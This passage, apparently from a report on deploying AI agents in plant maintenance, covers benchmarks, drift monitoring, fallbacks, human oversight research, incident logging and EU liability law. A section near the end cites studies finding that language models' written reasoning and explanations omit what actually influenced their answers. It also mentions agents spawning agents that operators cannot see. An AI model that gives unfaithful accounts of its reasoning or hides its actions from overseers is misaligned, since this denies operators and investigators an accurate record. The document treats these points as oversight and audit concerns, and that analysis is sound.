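*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging a benchmark by whether its ranking survives three changes: new tasks of the same kind, a different type of equipment, and reworded requests. Patel and colleagues would count their criticism as supported only if, among other conditions, the correlation fell below 0.85 in at least two of the three. They have not yet run the full study, and they acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to results in working plants, such as how often operators overrule an agent. The plant can use a ranking to choose which products to try, but it still has to test them on its own pumps.

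A high score may also depend on help that the agent won't have after release. In the maintenance benchmark PHMForge, Li and colleagues found that success fell by 21 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves. Their best agent reached 80.8% accuracy, and they cite 85% as the level usually required for unsupervised work. An agent with 85% accuracy would complete 20 independent jobs in a row only 4% of the time. Whether a 15% failure rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure, which might be a wasted inspection or a failing pump with no replacement bearing.

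### Writing more tests with a language model

Experts wrote the test tasks for AssetOpsBench by hand, which is slow to repeat for every type of equipment. Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to write tasks about power transformers.

Their software first builds a profile of the equipment from research papers, available sensor data and the agent's tools. It then decides how many tasks to write on each subject, such as sensor readings or work orders. Finally, the model drafts the tasks and repairs faulty ones, while fixed checks reject duplicates and tasks that refer to missing data. The software can also write requests that the agent should question. At the chemical plant, for example, it might request the vibration of pump P-1417, which doesn't exist.

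The team compared a basic version with a faster one, generating 50 tasks in each of three runs. The basic version took 408 seconds, while the faster one took 51 seconds when it could reuse a stored profile and 269 seconds when it had to build a new one. Average quality was 74.2 out of 100 for the faster version and 73.8 for the basic one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These figures show no harm from the shortcuts, but they don't show that the tasks are as good as those written by experts. Half the quality score came from whether an agent could carry out the task and give a plausible answer, as judged by a language model. This could lower the scores of difficult tasks, which are often the ones that expose a weakness. The study also did not cover pumps. A maintenance engineer at the chemical plant should check a sample of generated tasks and add cases from the plant's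 own breakdowns.

### When the old test no longer applies

A test result describes the software and equipment as they were on the day of the test. Wear can change the risk of failure and the normal readings. If vibration in healthy pumps rises from 2 to 3 mm/s as their couplings age, software trained on newer pumps will send fitters to inspect them unnecessarily. If engineers respond by raising every alarm limit, the software may then miss damaged bearings in newer pumps.

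Monitoring software can miss a familiar fault in new equipment. In the earlier example, a pit in the outer ring of a nine-ball bearing caused 90 knocks a second. The same pit in an otherwise identical bearing with eight balls would cause 80, and software that checks only for 90 could miss it. The plant should therefore treat a new type of pump or bearing as untested and begin again with shadow running.

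A change in operation can have the same effect on an old pump. Raising the shaft speed from 25 to 30 turns a second raises the nine-ball bearing's knocks from 90 to 108 a second. A change in operation can also make difficult conditions more common. Suppose the software errs in 4% of cases in hot weather and 0.5% otherwise. If a tenth of the test cases came from hot weather, the test would measure an error rate of 0.85%. In a summer when 60% of days are hot, the rate would be 2.6%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends reweighting test results in this way, which gives the higher rate without a new test as long as the error rate within each condition has not changed.

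A supplier's update can change every decision at once, even if the pumps stay the same. Instructions that worked with one language model may work badly with its successor, as happened in the beer game. The plant should require advance notice of updates in the contract, keep the old version available and run the new one in shadow beside it. It can then release the update to 20 pumps first, as it did with the original software. If a supplier can't keep a version fixed, the plant should limit the agent to work that people approve.

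### Watching 1,000 pumps

The monitoring software described earlier should give about 14 warnings a week and miss about one breakdown a month. The plant can use these figures to decide when to investigate and when to stop relying on the software.

| What the plant checks | Normal | Investigate | Fall back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps without a recent, valid reading | Under 1% | Over 2% | Over 10% |
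| Warnings in a week | About 14 | Under 8 or over 20 | Under 5 or over 25 |
| Known faults recognised, out of 100 recordings a week | About 90 | Under 85 | Under 80 |
| Breakdowns in a month without a warning | About 1 | 3 | 4 or more |
| Attempts to exceed a hard limit | 0 | Any that the limit blocks | Any that succeeds |

If warnings are independent, a week with fewer than five or more than 25 will happen by chance only about once in four and a half years. A quiet week deserves as much attention as a busy one, because software that has stopped detecting faults gives few warnings. But a heatwave may set off many warnings together, so the plant should adjust these limits after its first year.

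Breakdowns reveal a problem slowly. If the software began to miss half of all failures, the plant would have about a 73% chance of reaching the limit of four breakdowns in the first month, and by then they would have cost €200,000. A weekly test can reveal a problem sooner. Engineers give the software vibration recordings from 100 bearings with confirmed damage, none of them used in training. If the software still recognises 90% of such faults, it will score below 80 less than once in 1,000 tests. If its true rate has fallen to 70%, it will almost certainly score below 80. The recordings bypass the plant's sensors, however, so the plant needs the other checks too.

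A fixed rule outside the monitored software should trigger the fallback. The software then stops creating work orders, and planners return to replacing pumps at 336 days, with fitters measuring vibration by hand once a month. The order-up-to formula replaces the ordering agent, and the local controllers hold the last approved flows. If only one pump type is affected, the plant can switch only those pumps to the fallback. A named engineer should restore the software after finding the cause, because restoring it automatically could repeat the fault.

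### Rehearsing the return to manual work

At five minutes per pump, a monthly round of the whole fleet takes about 83 hours, or roughly half a full-time job. The plant should check whether this estimate is realistic before relying on it.

Twice a year, a plant could disconnect the software from 50 pumps that have spares for one shift. Fitters would measure all 50 pumps, a planner would write the work orders by hand, and a buyer would order one part without the software agent. The sensors would keep recording so that engineers could later compare the sensor readings with the fitters' measurements. The exercise would also show whether staff still have the skills to do these tasks themselves.

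The measurements should take about four hours. If they take eight, measuring all 1,000 pumps will take about 160 hours, and the plant will need a second fitter on call. If the planner can't produce a complete list of open repairs within an hour, the plant should postpone any wider release until the list is available without the software.

Before reconnecting the software, staff must enter the repairs and orders they handled by hand. Otherwise, the ordering agent may buy a second bearing when one is already on its way.

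## Keeping people able to supervise

A rehearsal shows whether staff can look after 50 pumps by hand for one planned shift. On every other day, the plant depends on people who approve, watch or review what the software does, and they may be busy, tired or out of practice.

### Three jobs with different needs

People can approve an action before the software takes it, supervise the software while it acts, or review what it did afterwards. A review comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it may help prevent later ones.

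| What the person needs | Approval | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for each action | Enough to act before harm occurs | Hours or days, before the error recurs |
| Information | The evidence for this proposal | The state of the plant and what the software is doing | A full record of decisions and results |
| Skill | Judging this kind of decision | Noticing trouble and running the plant by hand | Finding patterns in many decisions |
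| Authority | To refuse | To take over or stop at once | To change limits and withdraw permissions |
| A reachable alternative | Another repair date or supplier | A simpler controller or manual control | A way to correct or compensate for the result |

If one of the five is missing, the person provides little protection. A planner may see that P-417 needs an earlier repair, but that won't help if only the production manager can move the stoppage and they are on holiday.

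Time is the easiest to check. A planner who has to approve 200 actions in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks and no other work. The human check in the earlier cost comparison took 15 minutes (€15 at €60 an hour), so 200 such checks would take 50 hours, or more than six planners' shifts. One planner can do little more than see whether each proposal looks normal. If the software errs in 2% of cases, four of the 200 proposals are wrong, and the planner loses nothing by approving the other 196 without thinking.

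Supervisors may have even less time. In the reactor example, the cooling pumps had to speed up by the time the temperature reached 52°C. If an alarm goes off at 50°C and the temperature is rising by 1°C a minute, the operator has two minutes to understand the problem and act.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained over forty years ago why this operator is likely to be badly prepared. The argument of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, has five premises:

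1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which often includes dealing with abnormal conditions.
2. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than for ordinary control.
3. Skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also develops through use and fades without it.
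4. Good decisions require an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get one.
5. Watching is no substitute. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

Automation leaves people to handle the rare, hard cases but takes away the practice that prepared them to do so. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Plants in 1983 could still rely on operators who had once controlled them manually, but the next generation of operators would never have learned those skills.

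Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. If wear reduces P-417's output, its controller raises the speed to keep the flow at 100 cubic metres an hour. The operator sees a steady flow until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes, such as this rise in speed, and that they fail obviously instead of gradually.

### What happened when automation failed

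In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and the result. A positive correlation means that the result tended to rise with more automation.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
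| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first two rows fit Bainbridge's conclusion. The pattern was stronger in six experiments where greater automation meant that the software began to choose actions as well as analyse information. The correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in this group, but the meta-analysis's table shows that only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is less reliable than it looks.

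Rank correlations also ignore the size of an effect, so they don't show how much worse people performed. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who had no long-practiced skills to lose, so the results mainly support the premises about attention and an up-to-date picture, not the one about fading skill. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that such findings carry over to real plants, also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

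Some evidence on the effects of missed practice comes from education. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Because these students had failed to acquire a skill, the finding is closer to Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators than to the concern about experienced ones.

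### Accepting wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Frequent false alarms encourage under-reliance, as when F-35 crews learned to override signals that grounded airworthy aircraft. People can also over-rely on the absence of a warning, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls an omission error. For example, a fitter might walk past a rattling pump because the software hasn't flagged it.

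*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

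In a larger experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patients. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Highlighting the relevant medical data made little difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

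Some of these errors might have happened without the AI, because people and software may find the same cases difficult. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allowed for this by also recording AI suggestions that the doctors never saw. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they didn't. Seeing the suggestion may therefore explain about 17 of the 57 percentage points, though that difference could be due to chance.

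*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that this bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a clear bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Maintenance planners have a stake because they have to deal with the breakdown. But expertise does not always protect people, since the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task.

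The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a repair takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, planners will probably let more errors through.

Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that even highly accurate systems lead experts to do less independent checking and consider fewer explanations. Stein regards this as a human and organisational problem, not a failure of the AI model. On that view, a company that gives planners 2.4 minutes per approval shares the blame for what they miss.

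None of these experiments involved maintenance. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) covers predictive maintenance at a German car maker's chassis division with about 1,500 staff. Company documents and interviews with four employees revealed 77 challenges. Operators and technical experts investigated the causes of anomalies together and decided how to refine the system. This is a sensible way to improve warnings, but the interviews don't measure how often staff accept a wrong one.

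### 3,712 alarms in Ohio

In an alarm flood, operators receive more alarms than they can manage. Suppose a dip in the power supply stops 50 cooling pumps, and each sets off alarms for a stopped motor, low flow, low pressure and rising temperature. The operator gets 200 alarms with one cause, and an unrelated alarm from the reactor may be among them.

A flood like this contributed to two deaths at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. According to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*, the trouble began the day before, when water built up in a drum and liquid overflowed into other equipment. Operators then had to move naphtha, a flammable liquid, to other vessels.

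At about 6:09 pm on 20 September, naphtha began to fill a fuel gas drum that normally held only vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) describes how the naphtha overflowed through the vapour pipes into boilers and furnaces, several of which began to smoke. Two employees released liquid from the drum onto the ground. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which ignited and killed them both. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the release at more than 23,000 pounds (about 10 tonnes) and the property damage at $597 million.

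In the nearly 12 hours before the accident at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery, 3,712 alarms went off, or about one every 12 seconds. Even if four operators had shared them equally, each would have had less than 50 seconds per alarm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow. Its final report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), also lists preventing liquid overflow, managing abnormal situations and learning from earlier incidents as safety issues, so fewer alarms alone might not have saved the two employees who died.

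The refinery's operating company now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and investigates whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to the board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 21*.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms among the failings behind a 1994 accident in Wales, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. An independent flow measurement can reveal such an error if the operator has time to check it.

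Ranking alarms by importance may help operators. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. In an alarm flood caused by a cooling fault, the group with ranked alarms made fewer errors than the group without (p = 0.034). However, the team made 31 statistical comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance.

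Another group had the same alarms and on-screen procedures, plus AI support that detected faults early, explained their consequences and listed the steps to take. In two simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group without the AI. In the flood, the difference in errors between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.176). With only 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but it provides little support for relying on AI advice during a flood, when operators most need help.

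### When a person makes the decision worse

Some researchers question whether a person should check the software's decisions at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. They might still have done better than people without AI. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising where people alone outperformed the AI.

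Human review can make automated decisions less accurate. Suppose the software is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and a planner reverses 10% of them without being able to tell which are wrong. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, reversals help only when more than half of them are right.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a retailer of replacement car parts, where staff could override the software's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, presumably because past sales were a poor guide to demand, but hurt with mature and declining products. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that in one category of car parts, managers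 overrode the software about 48% of the time and made the right decision in only 53% of all cases.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could intervene earlier, by changing the forecasts that went into the inventory software. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. The two experiments don't compare the methods directly, but they suggest that people are more useful when they supply information the software lacks. At the chemical plant, a planner who knows that production will double in March should enter that in the forecast and let the formula calculate the bearing order. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests a similar division of work for the retailer, in which buyers choose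 the products and the software distributes them among the shops.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled out. A planner who sees the software's answer first is more likely to repeat its errors, which would reduce this benefit.

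### Fewer approvals, made more carefully

The plant could send the planner only the 20 of the 200 proposals where an error could cost the most, which would allow 24 minutes for each. The software would handle the other 180 within hard limits, and staff would review a sample the next day. Suppose a rushed check catches a quarter of errors and a careful one catches three-quarters. The 20 careful checks would then catch more errors than 200 rushed ones if those 20 proposals contained more than a third of all the errors. Even if they contained fewer, the careful checks might be worthwhile because the errors in those proposals cost more.

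For the most important of these decisions, the planner could choose a repair date from the vibration records before seeing the software's choice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that deciding first and treating the AI as a second opinion reduces over-reliance. This takes more effort, so it would be impractical for 200 decisions a day.

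### Showing uncertainty

A planner should see that P-417 will probably fail between day 22 and day 45, not just that it has "30 days left". A general warning that the AI can be wrong may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a study of 175 students who classified fictitious tissue samples, found that such warnings reduced the bias students acquired from an AI system.

Giving people more detail about an AI's advice doesn't always help them supervise it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed. When participants could see that the sources agreed, they accepted the advice more often but became no better at spotting errors. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their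 decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy mainly by making people accept more advice, which helps when most of it is right.

At the chemical plant, two analyses that both point to a bad bearing may seem like strong confirmation even if they use the same faulty sensor. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For P-417, the screen could display: "Vibration suggests bearing damage, but temperature is normal. In past cases like this, half the bearings were sound."

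### Planted errors and manual practice

Planting errors in the proposals shows whether approvers are still checking them. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. A few planted errors should do little damage, though. If the planner sees 200 proposals a day and four are already wrong, adding one error a day raises the share from 2% to about 2.5%. At that rate, collecting 40 results would take 40 working days. The plant should tell approvers that it runs these tests and use the results to adjust their workload. If it punishes people for missing planted errors, they may start rejecting sound proposals to be safe.

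Planted errors test operators' judgement but don't maintain their skill in running equipment. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should also practise general methods of diagnosis, not just fixed procedures.

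An operator who works 220 shifts a year and spends half an hour of each on manual control gets 110 hours of practice, compared with 16 hours from two eight-hour rehearsals. The plant could limit this practice to pumps with spares and keep the hard limits active. The experiments on automation failure support the case for practice, but they don't establish how much is enough. The plant could find out by timing operators in simulated emergencies and adding practice if they get slower.

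### How much one person can watch

Suppose each automated system needs an operator's attention once per eight-hour shift, for ten minutes at a time. An operator who watches 30 systems is busy for 300 of the 480 minutes, which looks manageable. But if the calls come at random, the chance that another arrives during a given ten-minute job is

1 − *e*^(−30 × 10/480) ≈ 46%.

With 12 systems, the chance is about 22%. Some calls can wait ten minutes, but a call about an overheating reactor cannot, so the plant may need to assign the reactor an operator with no other duties.

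These figures assume that calls are independent. A heatwave or a faulty update could affect all 30 systems at once, and even 12 might then be too many. The plant should therefore set the number from simulated emergencies in which several systems need help together, and arrange for a second operator to take over some systems when the first falls behind.

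## Establishing what happened and who is liable

A pump may injure someone even when enough operators are on duty. Investigators must then find out which programs and people contributed, and regulators, insurers and courts must decide who is liable. Most of the evidence will be records made before the accident, so when a plant hands a decision over to a program, it has to choose what to log.

### An accident on day 24

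Suppose that two years ago a data company copied the pump maker's manuals into the plant's maintenance database. For P-417 it listed a bearing with a load rating one-third higher than that of the bearing actually in the pump. The rest happens in just over three weeks:

- On day 2, a language-model agent "corrects" the estimate of 30 days using the listed rating. Bearing life rises with the cube of the rating, so 30 days become 71 (30 × (4/3)³). The agent moves the repair from day 20 to the next stoppage, on day 50. A planner has 24 hours to object and does not.
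- On day 5, another program raises the pump's load by 10%, which brings the real expected failure forward from day 30 to day 24.
- On day 22, vibration reaches 6.4 mm/s and sets off another warning. The operator sees a repair on the schedule and leaves the pump running.
- On day 24, the bearing seizes. The rule that stops the motor above 7 mm/s acts, but the coupling breaks before the shaft stops turning. A fragment goes through the guard and breaks the arm of a fitter who works for a maintenance contractor.

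Investigators can start by changing one fact at a time.

| Bearing record | Load | Repair | Expected failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Normal | Day 20 | Day 30 | Repaired in time |
| Correct | Raised | Day 20 | Day 24 | Repaired with four days to spare |
| Wrong | Normal | Day 50 | Day 30 | Fails |
| Wrong | Raised | Day 50 | Day 24 | Fails six days sooner |

On these estimates, the wrong record was enough to cause the failure, and the extra load only made it happen sooner. The load may still matter to the injury, because without it the failure would have come on day 30, when the fitter might not have been standing there. Telling the agent about the load would not have helped, because with the wrong rating its estimate would have moved only to about day 55, still after the new repair date.

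### The records investigators need

The table of causes was easy to draw up because the facts were given. In a real plant, investigators would have to recover the facts from several companies' systems.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would settle here |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor readings, the part record and its earlier values | Which load rating the agent used |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and settings in use on day 2 | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
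| Permissions | What each program could change, and who allowed it | Who let the agent postpone repairs without approval |
| Messages | Requests and replies between programs, with a shared job number | Whether the load change reached the agent |
| Limits in force | Alarm limits, permitted loads and stop rules at each moment | Whether 10% more load was allowed |
| Human actions | What people saw, for how long, and what they did | Whether the operator could see that the repair had moved |
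| Times | One time standard, and each clock's measured error | Whether the coupling broke before or after the stop command |

A clock error of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the controller logs its stop command at 09:14:07, and the device that collects vibration readings logs the coupling's break at 09:14:05. If that device's clock is three seconds slow, the coupling broke at 09:14:08, after the command. Investigators would then have to consider whether the sudden stop helped to break it.

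After the accident, a conscientious planner will correct the bearing number. If the database keeps only the latest value, the correction erases the error that investigators are looking for. The plant should keep every earlier value with the name of whoever changed it, copy the logs before anyone restarts the software, and lock away the broken bearing.

Storing every raw reading permanently is impractical. If 1,000 pumps were each monitored at the Italian tile factory's rate of 25,600 readings a second, they would produce about 4.4 terabytes a day at two bytes per reading. A plant could keep the summary figures permanently and the raw signal for a few days, and automatically save a permanent copy of the raw signal from the hours around any warning.

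The May 2026 guidance on AI agents treats lost accountability as a separate risk. In one of its scenarios, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and an error occurs. Nobody can tell which component or design choice caused it, because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also warn that agents may create other agents that operators can't see, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that the plant monitors.

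The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, including which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. The agencies also want independent monitoring that compares an agent's reports with the system's own records. For P-417, the maintenance database should therefore keep its own record of the change to the repair date, whatever the agent reports.

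A plant must separately decide how long to keep its logs. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a proposed American contract clause under which suppliers of AI to the government would preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Such a clause protects only logs that still exist when the incident happens. A plant that deleted its agents' logs after 14 days would have lost the record of the day 2 decision more than a week before the pump failed.

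### The agent's own explanation

Suppose the log also contains an explanation from the agent: "Repair postponed because the bearing has ample life left." This may be true, but it is weak evidence of why the agent postponed the repair. A language model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. It has no dependable access to the internal calculations that led to the decision.

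Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations of their own answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can also leave out what influenced its decision. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced them, but an investigator can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is complete.

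A better test is to rerun the same version of the agent, first on the original inputs and then with one of them changed. If it postpones the repair in 96 of 100 runs with the wrong load rating and in 4 of 100 with the right one, that is strong evidence that the wrong rating caused the postponement. The test takes many runs because the agent's choices vary. It also requires the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn, and a complete copy of what the agent read on day 2.

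The explanation still belongs in the log because it shows what the planner could read during the 24 hours for objections. A mismatch between what an agent announced and what it did is also a useful warning sign, and the May guidance advises plants to look for it.

For the wider investigation, the agencies recommend CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investigators map who or what controls each part of the system, then work out why each action seemed reasonable at the time and which check should have corrected it. At the plant, they might find that nobody had the job of comparing part records with the bearings fitters removed, and that the program that raised the load had no data on overdue repairs. Both faults would remain if the plant corrected only one bearing number.

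### Three separate questions

Liability involves three questions. The first is whether anyone broke a legal duty, and a regulator can act on a breach even if nobody was hurt. The second is who must compensate the fitter. The third is whether the companies involved have claims against one another under their contracts.

| Party | Duty to a regulator | Compensation for the fitter | Claims between companies |
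|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Maintain the pump, assess risks, coordinate safety with contractors | Possible, if it was careless | Can claim its losses from suppliers that broke their contracts |
| Employer (the contractor) | Protect its staff | Usually through accident insurance, regardless of fault | May recover costs from the plant |
| Pump maker | Safe design, guards and instructions | Likely, if the guard was defective | Depends on the warranty |
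| Software supplier | Depends on whether the software has a safety role | Possible, if the software was defective | Depends on what it promised, often up to a cap |
| Model developer | Mainly documentation for companies that build on the model | Possible, if the model was a defective component | Usually only with the software supplier |
| Data supplier | Few specific duties | Uncertain | Probably the plant's clearest claim |

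Compensation, civil liability and fines can fall on different parties. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance compensates an injured fitter regardless of who was at fault, and the fitter can usually sue the employer only for deliberate harm. An employer that broke its safety duties can therefore face a fine but no lawsuit from the fitter. The insurer may try to recover its costs from a pump maker or software supplier.

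If the failure cost the plant €50,000 and the software contract caps claims at €20,000, the plant may have to bear at least €30,000 unless it can recover that amount from the data company. The cap doesn't bind the fitter, who never signed the contract.

### The European rules and their dates

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, so the fitter can claim under it but the plant can't. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the pump dates from 2020 and the software from 2027, the old rules govern a claim about the guard and the new rules govern a claim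 about the software.

The directive expressly covers software, including AI, which the 1985 rules did not mention. It also makes manufacturers responsible for defects that arise later while the product is under their control, such as a missing security update (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

The fitter's main difficulty is proof. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. One presumption covers an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, which might include a pump that throws out fragments but hardly a postponed repair. Another, more useful against the software supplier, applies when the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, despite disclosure. The fitter then need only show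 that a defect or its link to the injury is likely.

The supplier will reply that its agent worked correctly and the record was wrong. The parties will then dispute how much safety people may expect. A court might find that software able to postpone safety-relevant repairs should have compared the listed bearing with the one on the last work order. The data company is harder to hold liable because the directive does not treat mere information as a product. The directive can cover a continuous data service that a product needs in order to work, but a one-off copy of some manuals looks more like information.

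National laws will differ because each country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. By August, Freeman and colleagues found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, while Germany and several others had published bills. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that the German bill had its first reading on 4 March and was due to take effect on 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, the fitter generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

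Two of the differences could affect this case. Germany's bill, unlike Finland's, keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. A model developer might use it for a previously unknown flaw. Denmark's bill would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, such as a timeline from scattered logs, while Finland's would not require new material.

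The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, governs what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. Machinery already on the market by then, probably including most of the plant's 1,000 pumps, stays under the 2006 directive. Under the new regulation, the instructions must list the inspections needed for safety and, where appropriate, the criteria for replacing worn parts. Where a part might still break apart, the machine must contain the fragments, so if P-417 were new, investigators would look closely at its guard.

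The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they are sold. These functions may not change their own settings in ways that could create a hazard, and the machine must be able to record data on safety decisions and keep it for one year. For safety software in general, the machine must keep a log of interventions and new versions for five years. The regulation requires these records only so that the authorities can be shown, on request, that the machine meets the rules. They cover safety functions but not the planning software that postponed the repair, so a plant that logged only what the regulation requires would have no record of the decision on day 2.

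Manufacturers have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks to delay the security and logging requirements until December 2027, and the consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry wants at least another 24 months for the AI provisions. The July 2026 amendment did not change the start date.

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July and mainly changes the AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" systems.

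| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Product liability: products placed on the market or put into service | After 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in critical infrastructure and employment | From 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
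| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The last row reflects a change in how the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to machinery. They will no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including quality management, logs and serious-incident reporting. The provisions it must reflect do not include the Act's separate duties for companies that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. For AI in machinery, those companies' obligations will come mainly from workplace-safety law.

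Neither program in the accident is clearly high-risk. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under its preamble, software intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. The program that raised the load fits that exclusion, but its failure endangered someone, so it could still meet the second half of the definition. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it were part of a product that requires outside assessment, and an agent in the plant's own planning system probably isn't.

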